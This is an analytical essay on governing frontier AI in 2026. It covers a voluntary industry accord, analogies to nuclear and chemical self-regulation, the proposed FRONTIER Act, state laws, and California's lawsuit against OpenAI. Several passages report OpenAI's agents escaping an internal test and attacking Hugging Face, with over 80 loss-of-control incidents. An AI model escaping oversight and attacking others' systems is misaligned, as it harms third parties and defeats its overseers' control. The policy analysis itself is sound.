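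*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq points out that it is not legally binding, sets no penalties, and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also names no auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that had little in common. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the text was public.

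Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is still a good one. If companies can choose their auditors and auditors can choose their methods, a company that wants an easy audit can probably find one.

### What the signatories have done since

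A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force would commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves.

ITPro reported that OpenAI named its four outside assessors in November and said the work supported its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on assessors' conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, none of which the accord required. thezvi thought it plausible that the programme satisfied the accord, but noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access, which was stronger than the accord's joint promise and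 harder to meet.

On 3 December, task force members met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce its controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

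Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does so by setting deadlines, which let anyone see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor may agree to a job without knowing which standards it will apply. Neither the White House nor the companies have said what happens to a signatory that misses a deadline.

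### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The cases differ in how many organisations took part, whether they shared a reputation, what happened to those that broke the rules, who could see a breach, and whether a public authority was ready to act.

| Case | Participants | Shared reputation | Sanctions | Visibility of breaches | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | All US reactor operators | Very strong, with shared liability | Grades, peer pressure, insurance costs | Good inside the industry, poor for the public | Strong: the NRC can shut a plant |
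| Responsible Care in the 1990s | More than 100 companies | Strong after Bhopal | Almost none | Poor, because members assessed themselves | Present for pollution law, but not for the codes |
| DNA moratorium | A small field of mostly academic scientists | Strong | Loss of standing, and later of grants | Good, because scientists publish | Public funders |
| Boeing 737 MAX | One manufacturer | Not applicable | Grounding, after two crashes | Poor, even for the regulator | Strong in law, weak in knowledge |
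| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Six accord signatories; eight or nine companies on Musk's list | Partial | Bad publicity | Mixed | Strong powers, no clear rules for using them |

The small number of frontier AI companies is a clear advantage. Six or nine chief executives can meet in one room, as INPO's do, and Musk's call every few weeks would be a reasonable way to start. But the accord doesn't include every frontier developer. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Microsoft, which builds its own frontier models.

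AI companies only partly share a reputation. The attack on Hugging Face increased public fear of AI in general and led Anthropic to check its own tests, but a customer who stops trusting ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that could not take each other's customers, so an engineer on loan to another plant was not helping a competitor. Under Musk's plan, competitors would test each other's frontier models, which is the largest difference between his plan and INPO.

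Private sanctions are the condition AI most obviously lacks. A developer that ignores a competitor's warning doesn't pay a higher insurance premium or lose a licence. The industry could copy part of the nuclear model by setting up a joint insurer that charged developers more after a bad review. This would work only if developers were liable for enough damage to want the insurance.

Breaches have become easier to see since embedded evaluators arrived, but much still depends on what the companies disclose. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI has yet to answer that claim in court. If the number is roughly right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

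The US government could serve as the regulator in reserve, since it has shown that it can take a model offline. But a nuclear operator that ignores INPO knows that the NRC has written rules, inspectors on site and control of its licence, while an AI developer has no such rules to follow. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported in June that the administration was mainly concerned with cybersecurity and national security. A developer might therefore expect the government to react quickly to a model that can hack banks and to ignore one that deceives its users.

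The DNA moratorium is a poor guide to AI pauses for different reasons. Its participants had little money at stake in 1974. Genentech, the first company founded to commercialize the technique, started in 1976. The moratorium also named specific experiments, so scientists could easily tell what to stop. A frontier AI developer that paused would give up revenue, and the dangerous part of its work is hard to separate from the rest.

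Frontier models also change much faster than reactors. INPO's teams can return to a reactor every two years and find mostly the same machine. OpenAI released one flagship model in September 2026 and a better one in November. A review of a single model may be out of date before anyone has acted on it, while a review of how the company monitors, trains and secures its models would stay useful longer. INPO's teams already focus on practices, spending much of their time watching people and very little testing the reactor.

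## The case for democratic rules set in advance, and the case against

Under rules set in advance, developers would no longer decide how much risk is acceptable or which precautions they can skip. Supporters and opponents of such rules disagree partly about facts, such as how much officials know, and partly about who has the right to decide. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, and a bill was pending in Congress, so readers can check some of the arguments against legal texts.

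### Who may decide how much risk the public runs

The most basic argument for public rules is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how large it is allowed to be. Frontier AI can harm people who neither build nor use it, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. No test can show how much risk is worth running, because that depends on what people value. A developer's engineers may know best how likely a disaster is, but this gives them no special authority to accept the risk for everyone else.

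In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A developer that can drop its precautions whenever it likes has this kind of power over the public, which is a reason to object even if the developer behaves well. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the people whom the promise protected had no vote on the decision.

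The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, shows how much AI rules can depend on value judgements. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. People who would receive little of the $100 billion could reasonably object to that risk.

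One reply is that legislatures represent only some of the people at risk. Only Americans elect Congress, but an American model could do as much harm in Nairobi as in Chicago. Another is that an arrangement can earn acceptance through its results. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes between legitimacy based on public participation and legitimacy based on solving problems well. If testing by competitors prevented more accidents than a statute did, the public might have good reason to prefer the testing.

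The second reply works well for technical choices, such as how to attack a safety filter, but less well for choosing how much danger to accept. The public can judge results only if companies disclose them.

American voters seem to want a say. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll therefore can't distinguish voters angry about electricity prices from those afraid of losing control of AI.

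### Rules that companies can read and contest

A second argument concerns the rule of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They should also apply to future conduct, and officials should follow them as written. Companies can then plan according to such rules, and a court can decide whether an official has broken them.

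American policy in 2026 did badly by this standard. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House shared draft safety standards with frontier developers that month but did not publish them. Musk's plan has a similar weakness, because an accused developer would have nowhere to appeal.

This argument should also appeal to people who distrust regulation, because a statute can restrain officials as well as companies. Friedrich Hayek, the economist best known for opposing central planning, wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the rule of law binds government to "rules fixed and announced beforehand".

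The FRONTIER Act's section on emergencies would do this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to explain its basis and state what would end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

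The best reply is that clear rules need a clear understanding of the danger, which nobody has yet. A precise rule, such as a limit on computing power, is easy to follow but may apply to the wrong models. A flexible standard, such as one requiring "acceptable" precautions, could cover the right models, but companies would not know in advance what counts as acceptable. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying procedures, such as who must report an incident and to whom, and letting regulators develop the technical standard, though companies would still have less certainty than Fuller wanted.

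### Companies that would not volunteer

Legal penalties can apply even to companies that refuse to join a private scheme, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting a law. The argument depends on the assumptions that the least careful developer could cause much of the danger and that the penalty would cost more than compliance.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ignored its audit or reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation lasting a year. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might be able to afford the fines, so the threat of prosecution would probably do more to deter its executives.

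Opponents can answer that courts already make companies pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, but that rules set in advance work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

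Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society. But a company with assets of $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth at most $10 billion to its owners, who will not pay for it. Insurance might not cover the rest of the loss. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

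Shavell's analysis supports lawsuits for ordinary harms and rules set in advance for extreme ones. But a regulator can enforce those rules only against companies it can find and punish. A foreign developer that puts its model's weights online and owns nothing in the United States could ignore an American fine. A company may also hide an incident if reporting it would lead to a penalty, which is a reason to punish concealment more heavily than the incident.

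### What a government backstop needs before an emergency

Musk and Hassett both want the government to act when private efforts fail. Supporters of advance rules argue that it can act only if it already has legal powers, expert staff and reliable information. The Boeing case shows that a regulator with ample power can still fail because it lacks information.

The main reason to set rules in advance is that AI incidents can unfold much faster than Congress acts. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted in mid-September that the House had one week left to act before a break that would last until after the November elections.

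Even a new law takes time to start working. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 February 2027, the main regulations would be due by 31 July, and developers would have until February 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. By comparison, OpenAI released two flagship models within about ten weeks in 2026.

The government would also need staff to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill on this point. The bill provides for an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the regulations, receive the incident reports and license outside verifiers. Trahan's office summarises nine sections of the bill, but none is about the new office's staff or budget.

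Opponents can argue that an official may misuse emergency powers, perhaps to punish a company that has criticised the president. The bill limits this risk by making a provisional order expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. Opponents can also say that export controls already provide a backstop, though no public rule sets out when officials will use them.

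### Whether officials know enough

Musk doubts that officials outside the industry can judge a frontier model. Hayek argued more generally in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge belongs to people doing particular jobs, and that no central authority can gather it all. In AI, an example could be an engineer's observation that one training environment rewards cheating.

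Officials do make basic mistakes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July. In fact, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. An official who made this mistake while drafting a law might regulate only releases and miss accidents during internal testing, like the one that prompted the law.

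Officials can also learn. California's complaint correctly places the alleged failure in OpenAI's testing, and government testers in the United States and Britain have found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. Hayek's argument is strongest against rules on how engineers must build a model, and weaker against a duty to disclose incidents, which exists because officials lack knowledge that companies have.

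### How quickly a statute goes out of date

Andrew Freedman of Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but doubts that legislators could write detailed rules that last. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said when Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill.

Limits based on computing power can become outdated. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in two years a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the limit, to build a model just as dangerous as one that needs 10²⁶ today.

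The bill lets the under secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. The under secretary could therefore easily exempt companies as large models become ordinary, but only Congress could extend the law to smaller models that had become dangerous. The EU's AI Act is more flexible because the European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction. The American bill does count the computing used for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would miss.

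Legislators can make a statute go out of date less quickly by putting goals in it and leaving test methods to a person or organisation that can update them. They then have to trust whoever sets the methods, which raises the problem of capture.

### Whose interests the rules would serve

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. A regulator can also gradually adopt an industry's point of view because it relies on the industry for information and staff.

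Vice President JD Vance similarly suspects that AI companies' requests for regulation are a "Trojan horse". At a Paris summit in February 2025, he advised asking whether safety rules requested by a large incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. Trump drew a different lesson from the companies' requests. In September, he dismissed calls for a slowdown and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they may seek rules that hurt their competitors more.

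This usually happens through fixed costs. If compliance takes 100 people who each cost $500,000 a year, it costs $50 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would pay about 1.5% of its yearly AI budget, while one that spends $1 billion over the same period would pay 15%.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by giving bigger companies more duties. Its framework and audit duties apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The most expensive duty, continuous assessment by an outside verifier, applies only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Vance's suspicion is reasonable as a general warning, but it doesn't fit these thresholds well because the heaviest duties fall on the companies he distrusts.

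The section that overrides state law is more likely to reflect capture. It would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A company facing strict state rules might gladly accept weaker federal ones in their place.

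Private rules are open to capture too, and outsiders have even less power to prevent it. Developers testing one another's models could write tests that suit their own products, and might also act as a cartel. A public agency at least has to consult on its regulations and defend them in court. As a further safeguard, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to act if the regulator does not. The FRONTIER Act's milder version is yearly reports to Congress on whether the outside verifiers are still independent of the AI industry.

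### Whether development would move abroad

National rules could push developers to other countries, or slow them down while foreign competitors carry on. How likely this is depends on which companies the rules cover. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, so a company gains little by moving its headquarters. Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more. Companies can also delay a product in Europe or withhold it, as Meta did with some of its AI models in 2024.

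California offers some early evidence that a law on frontier AI need not drive investors away. Its law took effect in January 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year. But half the money went to ventures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the law mostly requires paperwork, which is much less likely to deter investors than a compulsory pause of several months.

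### Governments that decline to act

The simplest objection to democratic rules is that elected governments may not make any. The Trump administration has preferred to leave AI safety to the companies, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills in a related AI package had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

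The argument from public consent poses a problem for supporters of regulation, because if voters elect a government that opposes AI rules, its refusal to act has some democratic authority. But a bill may also stall because a committee never schedules a hearing, which is hard to describe as a public decision to accept the risk.

The November elections improved the chances of legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The president can still veto their bills. To override him with every member voting, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

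The states may move first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they took full control of six more state governments. State laws can be demanding, but unless Congress overrides them, developers could face many different sets of rules.

Companies have a strong reason to test and pause voluntarily until governments act. But government inaction is a poor reason to plan for a permanent system without public rules, because governments can change faster than an industry's incentives do.

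### What the laws require

The table compares the main laws and bills. The most important differences are in the last column, because a duty to report a danger does not by itself stop anyone from releasing the model.

| Law or bill | Testing | Outside audit | Incident reports | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave | No general duty in the act | Serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
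| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer must publish its own method and a summary of results | None; it must describe its use of outside assessors | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer must publish its own safety protocols | None | Within 72 hours | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | The developer must assess catastrophic risks under a published framework | Yearly for large developers, continuous for the largest | Critical safety incidents, to the under secretary | The commerce secretary can suspend release, development or internal use |
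| California SB 813, a bill, as introduced in 2025 | Set by approved private bodies, for companies that opt in | By the same bodies | To the same bodies | None; a company could lose its certificate |

Illinois' SB 315 is a frontier-safety law like California's and New York's, and Trahan's office says the federal bill targets all three.

None of the laws or bills in the table makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving officials the power to stop a release. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test such models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act mainly covers models that companies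 place on the European market, so it may not cover a prototype used only inside an American laboratory.

Although the last column lists "None" for California's law, the law makes large developers' own safety promises legally binding. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. They can still weaken the framework, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

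The definition of an incident also matters. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. If an agent hacked a company without hurting anyone, the incident might have to qualify under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, which would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

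New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. This supports the sceptics' point that even a willing legislature may end up requiring disclosure rather than restraint.

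The FRONTIER Act could change again. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, which would help with the danger that worries Amodei and Pachocki most. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

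Other bills would give officials more direct power to stop AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a new safety agency.

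### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case tests whether a state can enforce a company's voluntary safety promises after something has gone wrong.

One of the state's two claims relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

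If a court agrees, a voluntary promise will have had legal force because it misled people, and the state would not need to show that OpenAI had a contract with the public. The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on a promise. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could harm a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the tests' social value.

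OpenAI has so far responded to the suit in the press. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models had done. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards.

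Similar accidents at other companies are a fair reason to regulate all of them, but they do not show that OpenAI's own assurances were accurate. The steps OpenAI took after July are relevant to what a judge should now order, but less useful for judging whether it misled people before the attack.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office. If a state with subpoena powers has trouble getting this information, a competitor with only an interface to the model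 would be even less likely to get it.

When OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions the company had made to his office, including a commitment to prioritise safety. A promise to a public authority is easier to enforce than one to the world at large, but "prioritise" is vague, so a company could say that it had put safety first and simply made a mistake.

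The fines may be small, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the fines would total $400,000. If it counted a million violations, for example by counting each customer who saw a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The request that would matter most for safety is for an injunction, a court order that would make the company change how it works.

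Even a complete victory for the state would come late. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. No court has yet ruled on the claims. A suit over misleading statements also gives companies a reason to promise less, unless the law requires them to publish their commitments, as SB 53 does.

Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law to try to prevent a disaster. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and they ask for court orders but no damages. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. If the groups won, a judge would have to design safety rules for five companies, with less time and expertise than a regulator has.

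### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

Legislators can combine industry knowledge with public power through what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own operations and sends them to a regulator, which can approve them or demand stricter ones. The company's compliance staff check that it follows the rules, and the regulator checks the compliance staff. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote it.

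A rule for a frontier developer might bar the sale of any model that attacks forbidden targets in more than 1% of a defined set of tests. Once the regulator approved the rule, the company could not relax it during a difficult launch. Under such a system, Anthropic could still have asked to drop its promise to pause, but someone outside the company would have had to agree.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that approving separate rules for every company could overwhelm a regulator. That problem is manageable with only eight or nine frontier developers. A harder problem is that companies will propose rules they already meet. The regulator can compare the proposals and ask why one company cannot accept a limit that another has offered, but it needs its own experts to judge the answer.

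SB 53 is about halfway to this design. It requires companies to write safety frameworks and penalizes companies that violate their own, but no official has to approve the frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum standards.

Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend a pyramid of sanctions. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence, so that it rarely needs the harshest penalty. Fathom thinks the FRONTIER Act's pyramid lacks middle steps, and wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early instead of having to wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

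### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a different combination in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, then license private regulators to make sure the companies achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete by finding better or cheaper methods, and governments would withdraw the licence of any that failed. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to hire such a regulator.

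SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have created a voluntary certification system. Companies certified by an approved private body would have had some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection might have attracted companies, but a developer that did not want to be examined could have stayed out.

The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The evaluators working at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 had no comparable duty or right of access.

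Companies could hire the most lenient verifier, so the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable protection. A verifier can keep its licence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception rewards honest criticism, though it may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

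A market of this kind works best when failures are common enough to be counted. Suppose a careless verifier approves models with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. It has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰), and meanwhile it will look as good as a careful competitor and probably charge less. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers on smaller incidents and on the quality of their work, which requires much of the expertise that the verifiers were supposed to supply.

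### Public goals and industry tests

In a third design, the law sets the goal and the industry helps choose the tests. Britain took this approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers choose the methods, but operators must present a safety case showing that each installation is safe enough, and a public regulator must accept it before they can operate.

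The EU's AI Act uses a lighter version of this approach, requiring companies to test the most capable models and reduce their risks. A code of practice explains how to do this in more detail. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the act's requirements, whereas a developer that declines to join Musk's plan has no obligations under it.

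Cross-lab tests could supply evidence under any of these designs. For example, a licensed verifier could ask xAI to run its hacking tests on an OpenAI model. The verifier would then read the transcripts and repeat the tests that produced the worst results. If it confirmed an imminent danger, it would report to the commerce secretary. xAI would contribute its expertise without deciding what happened to a competitor's product, and OpenAI could challenge the decision at a hearing and in court.
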